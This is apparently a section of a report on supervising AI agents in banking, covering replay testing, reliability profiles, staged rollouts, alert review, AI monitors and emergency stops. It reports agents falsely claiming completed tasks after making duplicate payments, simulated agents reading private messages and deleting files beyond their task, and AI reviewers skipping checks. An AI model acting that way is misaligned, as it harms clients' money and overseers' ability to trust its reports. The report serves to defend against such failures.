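| Same model and cases | Most common path, including inputs to each tool | 45% of runs |

The two papers count agreement differently, so the rise from 84% to 94% doesn't show that newer models are more consistent. Agreement also depends on the number of runs. If an agent gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs will all agree 73% of the time, but eight runs will all agree only 43% of the time.

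A different path may be harmless, such as two lookups in a different order, but it can also mean that the agent saw different evidence. In one *DFAH-Bench* case, Claude Sonnet 5 used the same four tools in the same order in all three runs and always referred the problem to a person. But in one run it worded its search differently and found no history, while in the other two it found a record of 50 earlier cases. In a less clear-cut case, that difference could have changed the decision.

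Consistency also doesn't make an answer right. *DFAH-Bench* compared two AI checkers that decided whether a banking action met written rules. One repeated its verdicts 99% of the time but was right on only 55% of requests, while the other repeated its verdicts 93% of the time and was right on 83%. The more consistent checker was wrong all three times in 46 sets of requests, compared with nine sets for the other.

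Repeated runs are still useful in a replay. If an agent mishandles a particular case one time in ten, a single run will miss the problem 90% of the time, while 30 runs will almost certainly expose it. Running 1,000 cases 300 times shows how consistent the agent is on those 1,000 cases, but it doesn't provide 300,000 independent cases.

Incomplete logs can hide differences too. When Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call from the records of 48 runs, the records still agreed perfectly with one another. A check for required tools caught half of the deletions, and comparing the records with a separate log, made as each tool finished, caught all of them. A test team should therefore collect evidence from the ledger or payment system as well as from the agent's own account.

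### Wording and silent updates

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, and simulated failures in the tools. Most models coped well with the failures. Many still did worse with reworded instructions, although the latest models had generally improved a little. Consistency remained low overall.

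These tests covered general research tasks and airline customer service, so the scores don't carry over directly to finance. The same weakness probably exists there, though, because a bank's clients all write differently. A replay should include several versions of each request and the same data in a different layout. In *DFAH-Bench*, changing only the layout altered one checker's verdicts more often than the other's.

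An agent's behaviour can also shift when the bank has changed nothing. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that a fault in the software that selects Claude's words had caused random errors (cited in Khatchadourian and Franco). The fault appeared only at certain batch sizes, so a small test might easily have missed it.

A firm can look for such changes by running the same 500 test cases every evening before live work begins. If random variation normally makes 5% of the decisions differ from the stored answers, the firm can expect 25 differences, give or take about five. Forty differences would be a good reason to keep the process under human control that night. A change that affected only five more cases would usually go unnoticed, so the nightly test can't replace checks on the live work.

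### What a reliability profile would record

Hsu and colleagues want firms to record the results of such tests in a standard document for each agent. Hsu, a former acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, co-chairs an MLCommons working group on AI agents that includes several banks. The US model-risk guidance of April 2026, SR 26-2, leaves out AI agents, and the proposal addresses that gap.

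Each profile covers one agent as a particular firm has set it up, including its model version, tools, login and permissions. The same model could need two profiles if one copy can only read invoices and another can pay them. The profile makes a claim about four things:

- how independently the agent works, on a scale from T0 (it only suggests) to T4 (it acts without approval at the time)
- the setting it works in, such as payment errors at a retail bank
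- the actions it may and may not take, from reading a file to moving money
- the controls around it, such as caps, approvals and logs

The profile also lists the floors, the evidence behind each statement, and the changes that would cancel the claim. An unattended payment process would be T4, which requires both software that blocks any action outside the agreed limits and a tested safe state for when the agent can't continue.

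Assurance has three levels. At Level 1, the firm compiles its own documents and settings without running the agent. At Level 2, the firm tests the agent, and at Level 3, an independent assessor runs the tests. The overall level is the lowest achieved on any of the four parts, so independent tests of an agent's permissions can't make up for untested controls.

In both of the draft's detailed examples, a profile lasts one month or until a material change. This suits a high-volume process better than a low-volume one. A process with 200 items a night handles about 6,000 in a month, which is enough to rule out an error rate of 1 in 2,000 but too few to support a claim of 1 in 100,000 before the profile expires.

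In the September 2026 draft, Hsu and colleagues list how many runs are enough as an open question, and describe compiling profiles for real agents as the next step. There is no evidence yet that agents with good profiles cause fewer losses.

Shen's proposals are simpler. A firm would record the model version, the data used and the version of the firm's own software around the model, so that an auditor could reproduce any important result. It would also check the model's output against a second tool's and require new approval for material changes, such as opening a tool to many more users. Shen draws on experience in finance but illustrates the controls with hypothetical cases, not trial results. The consistency tests suggest that an auditor won't always be able to reproduce an answer from these records, so the firm should also keep the original output and every tool's response.

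### Changing the software without losing the evidence

Test results apply only to the version tested, so a firm should use version pinning, which means requesting a specific version of a model from the supplier instead of the newest one. It should also keep its own instructions, tools and data formats fixed, since a change to any of these can alter the results. Even with pinning, a firm may be unable to confirm that the model has stayed the same. In *DFAH-Bench*, the suppliers' replies carried the requested model names, but Khatchadourian could not verify that the same model handled every request. Suppliers also retire old versions, so the firm needs to start testing the replacement while the old one still works.

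Hsu and colleagues would normally cancel a profile when an agent gets a new kind of work, more consequential actions, a different owner or a model change that could affect tested behaviour. Removing an important control would cancel it too. They would also give a shared platform its own profile, because one faulty tool on it can affect every agent at once. If that profile lapses, the profiles of all the agents that rely on the platform lapse too.

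How much to retest is still an open question. A firm could reasonably repeat the replay and broken-input tests after any change in instructions, and add shadow running for a new model or tool. A new type of payment should go through all five stages. An urgent security repair can't wait for weeks of shadow running, so the firm could replay its main cases the same day and lower the caps until it finishes the other tests.

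A staged release limits the damage from faults that testing missed. Knight Capital's 2012 loss followed a faulty software release. In the earlier example, an update caused errors in 5% of 5,000 items an hour and cost $5 million an hour. If the new version handles only 1% of items, chosen at random, the same fault causes two or three errors an hour and costs $50,000. A good check should still find it quickly.

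The small share also limits what the firm can learn. Over ten hours the new version handles 500 items, enough to rule out only error rates above 0.6%. At a 10% share, it would handle 5,000 more the next night. If each error costs $20,000, the firm may want to stay at 10% for weeks. It should make each increase on a morning when the engineers are at work, and never just before a weekend or month-end.

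The firm also needs a tested way to return to the old version. Suppose staff withdraw the new version after it has created 300 payments and released 180. If the old version restarts the batch, it could make those 180 payments twice. The earlier rule that each invoice can support only one payment prevents this, provided both versions use the same record of paid invoices. The old version must also be able to read any records the new one has written. If the AI vendor has already withdrawn the old model, the firm has to go back to fixed rules or trained staff.

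A rehearsal on an idle system would miss most of these problems. The firm should rehearse during the small-limits stage, with payments in progress, as part of the night-time drill for stopping the process. The rehearsal passes if the person on call restores the old process within the time the firm can tolerate and the next reconciliation shows that every payment was made exactly once.

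## Supervising a process that runs through the night

Testing can't rule out a rare fault, so a firm also has to notice one while the process is running. On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, two teams at Citigroup's London brokerage were assigned to watch for bad orders. A trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. Neither team caught the mistake. The trader found it about 15 minutes later, after the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares.

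### The $444 billion basket

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, both fined the firm. The times below come from each regulator's *Final Notice* (2024).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:48 | The team that watches the firm's own orders hands over to another desk because of planned leave |
| 08:54 | The trader starts entering the order and types 58 million in the wrong field |
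| 08:56 | A pop-up lists 711 warnings, and the trader overrides all those that allow it |
| 08:56:40 | Software starts selling, and 284 alerts reach the covering desk in six seconds |
| By about 09:02 | An index of European shares has fallen by just over 4% |
| 09:07 | The trader notices a wrong position in the risk system |
| 09:10:30 | The trader cancels the order after several attempts |
| 09:31 | A second monitoring team emails the covering desk |
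| About 13:30 | The second team, still without a reply, follows up |

The order screen had one field for a dollar value and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader entered 58 million in the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the software created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion. The trader then checked the total, but a data feed had failed, so the software used −1 as the missing price and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the number the trader expected.

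The pop-up displayed 18 warnings at a time. Most were soft blocks, which a trader can override, and one click on "Override soft warnings" dismissed them all without scrolling. One soft block should have shown the value of the whole basket, but it gave no figure because the feed had failed.

Hard blocks on single stocks cancelled 58 orders worth $248 billion. A final window then showed the total value of the rest, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". A warning that gives the amount is therefore not always enough, though one might have stopped Citibank's checker in the Revlon case.

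The trading software rejected another $7 billion, bringing the blocked total to $255 billion, and began working through the remaining $189 billion. No hard block applied to the basket as a whole. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and its 2022 limit of $4 billion would have cancelled the entire order. London added the same limit 11 days after the error.

The team on leave was understaffed, with one job unfilled for a year. The covering desk, which normally watched clients' orders, didn't escalate any of the 284 alerts, each for an order above $25 million. Its staff were answering clients who asked why the market was falling. They called other trading desks and read the newswires for an explanation, and didn't at first suspect their own firm. The second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, so the team saw only a small part of the problem.

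Automatic controls did more than either team, suspending 242 orders worth $163 billion during the selling. One of them halted a stock when its price had moved by 15%. The firm had raised that threshold from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since.

The firm sold about $100 million of shares a minute. At that pace, it would have sold about $3.5 billion by the 09:31 email, which nobody answered. The error cost the firm $48 million, plus fines of about £62 million.

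### How many alerts people can read

The covering desk missed 284 alerts on one bad morning. A large unattended process can produce far more on an ordinary day. Suppose it handles 1,000,000 items a day, 100 of them are wrong, and a monitor catches 95% of the wrong items but also flags 0.5% of the correct ones. The monitor raises 95 true alerts and about 5,000 false ones, so only about one alert in 54 is real. At three minutes each, checking them all takes about 255 hours a day, or 32 people working eight hours each.

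The firm needs 32 reviewers every day, including weekends. If each works five days a week, it has to employ about 45, plus cover for holidays and illness.

Nearly all the work comes from false alarms, because correct items outnumber wrong ones by about 10,000 to one. The table compares this monitor with two others.

| Wrong items caught | Correct items flagged | Alerts a day | Hours of review | People | Wrong items never flagged |
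|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.5% | 5,095 | 255 | 32 | 5 |
| 95% | 0.1% | 1,095 | 55 | 7 | 5 |
| 80% | 0.05% | 580 | 29 | 4 | 20 |

A firm has to measure the monitor and its reviewers together. Judged alone, the third monitor looks worst because it misses 20 errors a day. Suppose, though, that reviewers recognise only 70% of the real errors among the first monitor's thousands of false alarms, but 95% of those on the third's short list. Then about 33 wrong items a day get past both the software and the reviewers with the first monitor, compared with 24 with the third.

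How alerts are ordered and grouped also matters. In 2018, the same Citigroup business lost $2.7 million after a desk split up an oversized purchase and sent part of it to an exchange without the matching sale. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that the monitoring system didn't rank alerts by value or link related orders, so staff worked through them in sequence. Ranking and grouping might also have helped in 2022, because one alert at the top of the screen for $189 billion of orders from one trader would have been harder to overlook than 284 separate lines.

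Software could pause the process when alerts become unusually frequent, without waiting for anyone to read them. In the example, the monitor raises about 35 alerts in a typical ten minutes, and a common-cause fault that spoils 5% of items would add about 330. If items arrive evenly through the day, random variation would almost never produce 80 alerts in ten minutes, so the software could pause the process at 80.

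### What people miss

Supervisors who wait for a rare event, rather than judge one case after another, quickly become bad at watching for it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which considers the staff who supervise automated plants and aircraft, cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. An automatic alarm therefore has to watch for the event. Requiring staff to keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

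People who judge cases are prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a computer's output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a clerk follows wrong advice, for example by approving an account number that an agent misread. In an error of omission, the clerk misses a problem, such as a duplicate payment, because the software didn't flag it.

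The clearest figures come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The AI was simulated, and its 30% error rate on those 40 mammograms is far higher than a bank would accept, so the size of the effect may not carry over to payments. The experiment still suggests that hiring experienced reviewers reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

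In a larger experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked about 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They reported in a conference abstract that the participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the system was biased. Bias is hard to see in a single application, so this result reflects people's ability to detect a pattern more than carelessness. A payments reviewer has the same difficulty with a fault that makes every amount slightly too high.

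The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra work. A bank can create this problem by accident if approving a payment takes one click and rejecting it requires a form.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closest to testing how people supervise an AI agent. In the study, 113 people outside the software industry watched a simulated agent attempt 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its assigned task. Those who had to approve every action let through 40% of the seven. Nearly all of them approved one that looked harmless, a call to an airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, they still let through 32%, including actions such as reading private messages and permanently deleting a file.

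Another group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance and received 11 prompts on average instead of 18. They approved 67% of the unauthorised actions that reached them, so fewer prompts didn't make people more careful. The comparison is imperfect, because people who had banned a type of action never saw a prompt for it, and some of the group joined later and weren't randomly assigned. The participants also had no money at stake and may have liked some of the unauthorised actions.

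Yan's session lasted about 11 minutes, too short to show what happens late in a night shift. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited, and argues that someone who gets five requests a day will read them, while someone who gets 500 will start clicking "approve". Its results come from modelling, not from experiments on people. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) provides some evidence from real use. It examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision.

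Citigroup had a similar problem in November 2020, when a trader on the same desk closed a pop-up warning about price limits and later explained that traders often saw it. The warning was valid, though the loss was minor. Internal auditors also reported that year that nobody was checking whether traders' overrides were appropriate.

A clerk who only approves repairs also gradually forgets how to make them. Bainbridge pointed out that people have to take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual just when they have had the least practice. She also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Strauch (2017), a retired US transport accident investigator, concluded that the problems she raised were still unresolved.

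### Whether human review gives false comfort

These results support the serious objection that human review makes managers feel safe without making the process much safer. Yan's participants reported a high level of control in every version of the test, including the one that let through the most unauthorised actions. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the study by Gaudeul and colleagues that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

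Overestimating how many errors reviewers catch can be expensive. Suppose an agent gets 50 payments wrong in a night and managers assume that reviewers will catch 95% of them, leaving two or three to go out. If the reviewers catch only 60%, as in Yan's test, 20 go out. If each payment is $20,000, the firm loses about $350,000 a night more than it planned for.

Regulators nevertheless expect people to supervise. The FCA criticised Citigroup for having too few skilled staff on the monitoring desk, and its remedy was better monitoring as well as the hard block that Citigroup lacked. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), it also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of their tendency to over-rely on the output. That awareness is hard to verify, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act*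 (2025) argues that for now only expert testimony can prove that this tendency affected a decision.

The best reason to keep people involved is that they can deal with situations nobody wrote a rule for. The German research institute HIIG studied credit lending and found human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues more broadly that safety engineers tend to treat people's variable behaviour as a liability, although few safety measures would work without it. People also discovered the mistaken Revlon payment, the $81 trillion credit and the $444 billion basket. These examples somewhat overstate how well people catch errors compared with software, because errors that software blocks rarely become public.

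The people who approved the individual transactions missed all three errors, which were found later when someone looked at a balance or a position. This suggests that both sides of the argument are partly right, and that people are more useful for noticing that a total makes no sense than for approving a long series of items. A night supervisor should therefore spend most of the shift on balances, positions and unusual cases. People can still approve individual payments, but the firm should expect them to catch only the share of errors they catch in tests.

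### What makes supervision real

A supervisor needs the authority to stop the process. Citigroup's second team reported a fault by email, but an email can't stop a fault. The person on duty should be able to pause payments or quotes immediately, without asking the manager who owns the process, and should face no penalty for a false alarm. If a needless pause costs $10,000 and an hour of a real fault costs $5 million, pausing is worthwhile even if only one suspicion in 500 is correct. Forced sales are an exception, because delaying them can also be dangerous.

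**Time to decide** is often shorter than firms assume. In an earlier example, a firm had to stop a fault within 24 minutes to keep its loss below $2 million. Bainbridge noted that plant operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone woken at 3 a.m. hasn't had that time. If that person takes 10 minutes to log in and 20 to understand the problem, the 24 minutes have passed. Software should therefore pause a fast process and let the person decide whether to restart it.

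An office that opens from nine to five on weekdays is staffed for 40 of the week's 168 hours, or 24%. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, or about five with holidays and illness. A bank with offices in London, New York and Singapore can have each one watch the process during its own daytime, with half an hour of overlap at each handover.

The rota has to follow the opening times of the markets that the process trades in, since they can be open on a local holiday, as the European exchanges were on Britain's. The covering staff also shouldn't have another job that gets busier in the same emergency, as Citigroup's staff did when clients began calling about the falling market. If a post is unstaffed, software can lower the process's limits until somebody fills it.

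Planted test errors show whether reviewers are paying attention. Airports similarly project images of weapons onto X-ray scans of luggage. If a bank plants ten errors a day and the reviewers catch 270 of 300 in a month, their catch rate is about 90%, give or take 3.5 percentage points. A planted payment must exist only in the review queue, with no connection to the payment system, so that no money moves if a reviewer approves it.

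*Counting the Bandages* (2026) warns that planted errors can overstate how many real ones reviewers catch, and cites research showing that people miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare. Planting makes errors more common, so reviewers may catch them at the measured rate only while the planting continues. Bainbridge also warned that if a firm artificially raises a computer's failure rate, staff will stop trusting the computer. The bank can reduce that risk by telling reviewers right after each test that the error was planted.

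**Limits on cases per reviewer** give reviewers enough time for each case. At six minutes each, a reviewer can handle 80 cases in eight hours without a break, so 60 is a more realistic limit. Once every reviewer has reached the limit, the process should hold further items or slow down. Yan's results suggest that a shorter queue won't be enough by itself. *Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely less on an AI system when they have to decide before seeing its answer. For a large payment, the reviewer could be required to enter the account number from the invoice before seeing the agent's version.

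**Doing some of the work by hand** helps staff keep their skills. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift, or practice on a simulator. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends regular exercises without AI, moving people between tasks, and assigning oversight to those with the expertise to judge the output. A night team could repair 20 exceptions by hand each shift and then compare its answers with the agent's, which would also help the bank measure how often its staff currently make mistakes. Bainbridge observed that the most reliable processes may need the most practice, because staff almost never have to step in.

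Experienced supervisors may be good at choosing what to check. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic data in which experienced users of AI agents approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agents more often. This is consistent with people choosing what to check, but the data don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

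### AI systems that watch other AI systems

An AI monitor is a model that checks another system's work and raises an alert or blocks an action. It can check every item as quickly at night as during the day, but it also makes mistakes.

For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93, so using different systems helped considerably. However, Litvak didn't measure false alarms, and each added monitor produces more of them. In the example with a million items a day, a second monitor that wrongly flagged a different 0.5% of correct items would raise the total to about 10,000 alerts a day.

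In all seven of the errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from a paper. A monitor that reads an agent's payments could similarly miss a payment that the agent never made. To catch it, the monitor needs an independent list, such as all the invoices due that night.

AI reviewers can also check too little. *Counting the Bandages* tested reviewers, apparently language models, on drafts of which 30% contained a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true rate, every reviewer looked something up and no wrong figure got through. When the instructions put the rate at 3%, 29 of 40 reviews included no lookup, and 22.5% of the documents went out with a wrong figure. Reviewers corrected the error whenever they looked up a line that exposed it. A bank should therefore use ordinary software to force the lookup rather than let the monitor decide whether to do one. Even then,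 the monitor may ignore what it finds, as agents often did in the study of failed runs described earlier.

An AI monitor may be most useful for sorting alerts before people read them. Suppose it dismisses 90% of the 5,000 false alarms and 5% of the 95 real ones. People then have about 590 alerts to read, which takes 30 hours instead of 255, but the 4,500 dismissed alerts include about five real errors a day. If reviewers recheck a random 300 dismissed alerts each day, their chance of finding at least one of these errors is 28% on a given day and about 90% over a week. Rechecking can therefore reveal a weakness in the monitor within a week or so, but too late to stop most of the payments.

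The monitor should be able to pause an item or call a person, but it shouldn't be able to release payments, raise limits or edit its own log. Like any second checker, it also needs its own source of information.

Finally, the firm has to know that the monitor is working. In May 2021, Citigroup's software sent an exchange about 600 orders a second for the same stock and generated more than a million before staff stopped it. A bug had switched off the control that should have blocked duplicates, so the teams watching for its alerts saw nothing wrong. The exchange noticed the problem first. Bainbridge had recommended "alarms on alarms" to catch this kind of failure. A bank can send the monitor a harmless test item with a known error every ten minutes, and have separate software pause the process if no alert comes back.

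## Stopping the process, recovering, and coping when a supplier fails

A monitor that spots a fault is useful only if someone or something then stops the process. Stopping can also cause losses, and the firm still has to find out what the process did before it can safely restart. Knight Capital's loss in 2012 shows how much money a firm can lose in the first few minutes.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

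On 1 August 2012, the New York Stock Exchange opened a new programme for small investors' orders, and Knight Capital changed its order router to take part. The router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traces a fault in the router back nine years.

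In 2003, Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. The function had counted the shares traded for each customer order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005, engineers moved the counter to another part of the router and didn't retest Power Peg. If anything switched it on again, it would keep sending orders indefinitely.

The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. The staged release probably gave little protection, because the exchange's programme hadn't started and the new code had no live orders to process.

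At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began emailing staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When trading began, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth sent orders without stopping. Senior staff soon saw a large position building up in an account for trades the software couldn't match to a customer order. Their monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit or raise alarms, and it fell behind when volumes were high. The account also held positions from other sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones had come from.

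Engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Rolling back is normally a sensible response to a bad release, but here the old version contained the fault.

Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then, it had made more than 4 million trades covering 397 million shares while trying to fill 212 small customer orders. It was left with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and short positions worth $3.15 billion in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

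### The limit that would have stopped it

Knight already had a suitable limit, a $2 million cap on the total position in the account where the unwanted trades collected, but it hadn't connected the cap to the software that sent orders.

The unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion, or about $2.5 million per second over the 45 minutes. At that pace the account would have reached its cap in under a second. Only one of the eight servers was faulty at first, but even at an eighth of the pace the account would have reached the cap in less than seven seconds. The table assumes that positions grew at a steady rate and that Knight's loss was always 7% of the total position.

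| Limit | When it would have blocked orders | Position | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million cap on the account | Within a second | $2 million | $140,000 |
| Illustrative $500 million cap on the whole firm | After about 3 minutes | $500 million | $35 million |
| None (what happened) | After 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

The SEC criticised Knight for not comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it. If a customer asks for 500 shares and the router has already bought 500, the next order to buy is wrong. Software could have made this simpler check and stopped the router even sooner, as soon as it finished filling the first affected order.

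Any such limit also has to count orders the firm has sent that haven't been filled, which Knight's limits for its trading groups didn't do. Otherwise, a desk with a $2 million cap and a $1.9 million position could send another $5 million of orders before the first one was filled.

### What trading rules require

The American rule that Knight broke, Rule 15c3-5, requires brokers to have automatic controls that check orders before they reach the market. The controls must block orders that would take the firm or a customer over a preset credit or capital limit. They must also block apparent duplicates and orders with an obviously wrong price or size, whether the error appears in a single order or a series over a short period. The rule had been in force for about a year when Knight made its losses. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, its first under the rule.

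The European Union's rules for algorithmic trading (RTS 6) are more detailed. They require limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends. Another control disables a trading strategy after it has run a set number of times, until a named member of staff turns it back on. Alerts must reach staff within five seconds. Firms also need a **kill function**, which lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue. The American rule doesn't mention a kill function, although the SEC said Knight's engineers needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

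A kill function can't undo trades already made. If Knight had used one ten minutes after the market opened, it would still have had about $1.5 billion of unwanted positions, assuming they built up at the average pace. Preset limits are therefore more valuable than a kill function for a fast process, and the kill function covers faults that the limits miss.

These rules cover orders sent to markets, but not supplier payments, journal entries, trade matching, or the valuation of a client's collateral. General resilience laws apply to those systems but don't require the same checks on each item, so a firm that wants such checks has to build its own. It can compare the total leaving the bank with the total of unpaid invoices, much as Knight should have compared its orders. It can also block an agent from posting to the ledger once the entries outnumber the bank lines and trades they are supposed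 to record.

### Designing a stop

The firm should decide in advance what triggers a stop, who may order it, what it halts and what state it leaves behind.

The triggers for stopping a process should include totals as well as single suspicious items. A payment process might stop if it has sent more money than the night's invoices justify, if the bank balance and the ledger differ by more than $50,000, or if its monitor stops reporting. The software should stop the process automatically when any of these happens. Anyone in operations should also be able to order a stop, because the first person to notice the fault may work on reconciliation or answer clients' calls. Restarting can require two people, including one who didn't work on the repair.

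A stop has to take effect at the last point before money or orders leave the firm. Telling an AI agent to stop isn't enough, because other copies may still be running and ordinary software may keep resending failed requests. The payment system should reject the agent's login and hold all queued payments. For trading, the firm should block new orders at its connection to the exchange and cancel outstanding orders.

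The emergency switch also shouldn't depend on the systems it may have to stop. If the switch, the payment process and the login service all run on one cloud provider, an outage there could disable the switch while payments already at the bank continue. The firm needs a second way to reach its bank or exchange, such as a phone line with agreed passwords.

A routine pause can let the software finish the item it is working on, which leaves fewer half-completed transactions. If the software may be acting on false instructions, the firm should cut its access immediately and sort out the unfinished items afterwards. In both cases, the software should save a list of which items it had created, approved, sent and confirmed.

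Engineers should look for the cause only after the stop has taken effect. Knight's staff changed the software while it was still connected to the market, so a wrong guess about the cause made the losses grow faster.

### Stopping does harm too

Suppose a bank's software buys $50 million of bonds, then stops before selling the futures that would hedge them. A 1% fall in bond prices would then cost the bank $500,000. If the software had stopped before buying the bonds, the stop would have cost the bank very little.

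The cost also depends on which obligation the bank misses. Under European Union rules, the penalty for delivering actively traded shares late is about 0.01% of their value per day, or €1,000 a day on a €10 million trade. But if a missed margin call puts the bank in default, the clearing house can close the bank's whole portfolio. A single switch that stops both share deliveries and margin payments doesn't account for this difference.

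Each process therefore needs its own **safe state**, a condition in which it can wait without causing much harm.

| Process | What stops | What continues | Harm if the stop lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier payments | New payments, and any not yet sent | Urgent payments, which a person releases one at a time | Late fees and missed deliveries |
| Matching and settlement | Clearing of exceptions by software | Settlement of trades that both sides have confirmed | Missed settlement dates |
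| Ledger | Entries by agents | Collection of bank and trade records for later posting | Decisions based on old cash balances |
| Quoting | All quotes | Hedging of positions the firm already holds | Clients cannot trade |
| Paying margin calls | Payments above an agreed amount | Smaller payments to the clearing house from a separate account | Default |
| Liquidating clients | Large sales | Warnings to clients and small sales agreed in advance | Growing shortfalls |

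The safe states also have to work together. If the ledger stops but payments continue, the payment software may rely on a cash balance that is several hours old and overdraw the account. The cap on payments should therefore drop automatically when the ledger stops.

Some safe states last only for a limited time. A firm can safely hold a payment only until its deadline, whereas cancelling quotes remains safe as long as the firm can hedge its positions. The person on call needs a list of these deadlines, ordered by the harm that missing them would cause.

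### Payments that may already have gone

Suppose a payment process stops halfway through 1,000 payments. The bank has confirmed 600, and the process never sent another 380. It sent requests for the last 20 but got no reply. If ten of those went through and each payment is $20,000, resending all 20 would pay $200,000 twice. Resending none of them would leave ten suppliers unpaid.

Checking with the bank before resending a payment can still result in a duplicate, because the bank may not have finished processing the original. A request sent at 2:00:00 might not appear in the bank's records at 2:00:20. If the agent then sends it again and the original goes through at 2:01:30, the supplier receives both payments.

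In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) proves that checking whether a request went through before resending it can't, on its own, prevent duplicates unless the sender knows the longest time a request can take. Until a slow request goes through, every check gives the same result as for a lost one. An agent that always resends lost requests will therefore sometimes resend slow ones too.

Li tested nine recent models on simulated business tasks that included charging customers, sending emails and opening support tickets. The six strongest models repeated an action in 0.5% of runs when it had gone through but the reply was lost, and in 56% of runs when it was still in progress. Three commercial programs for running agents and a minimal one gave nearly the same results, so changing that software would probably not help much.

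Waiting before checking works if the delay is short and known. When every slow request took 90 seconds, waiting two minutes produced the right result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour produced the right result in only 84% of runs.

A unique transaction key is a better solution. The sender attaches a reference to the request, and the service carries out only one request with that reference. If the sender repeats the request, the service returns the original result. The table shows how often four of Li's models caused a duplicate.

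| What happened to the request | Only some services accept keys | Every service accepts keys | Software also adds any missing keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| It succeeded, but the reply was lost | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| It succeeded, but the service reported an error | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| It succeeded after a delay | 61% | 9% | 7% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% | 7% | 0% |

The high figures in the second column come mostly from emails, tickets and other actions without keys, since the simulated billing service accepted keys from the start. For actions that accepted a key, the strongest models caused duplicates in only 1.5% of the relevant runs. A bank whose payment service enforces keys should therefore expect fewer duplicates than the column shows.

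The firm can't rely on the agents to report the remaining duplicate payments. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so the recovery team has to count payments in the bank's records.

Li found that agents caused fewer duplicates when they had no way to look up the result (13%) than when they had one (about 30%). The strongest models usually asked a person when they had no lookup, but relied on the lookup when they had one, even though its answer could be out of date. A firm should therefore label each lookup with the age of its data and make the software refer uncertain payments to a person.

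### When the agent rewrites its request

Transaction keys work only if the second attempt uses the same key as the first. Ordinary software can save the key and send it again, but an AI agent may write a new request. Wang and colleagues note that a key derived from the original request may then no longer match.

This problem is worst after a restore, when software returns an agent to an earlier saved state. The agent loses its record of anything it did since then, but the bank doesn't undo the payment. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent make a transfer at a simulated bank, then restored the agent to its state just before the transfer. It wrote a new reference and paid again in all ten trials, but never paid twice in ten trials without a restore. They tested only one fairly small model, but they also found reports of repeated or leftover actions in all 12 agent systems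 they surveyed. None of those systems guaranteed that an action would happen only once.

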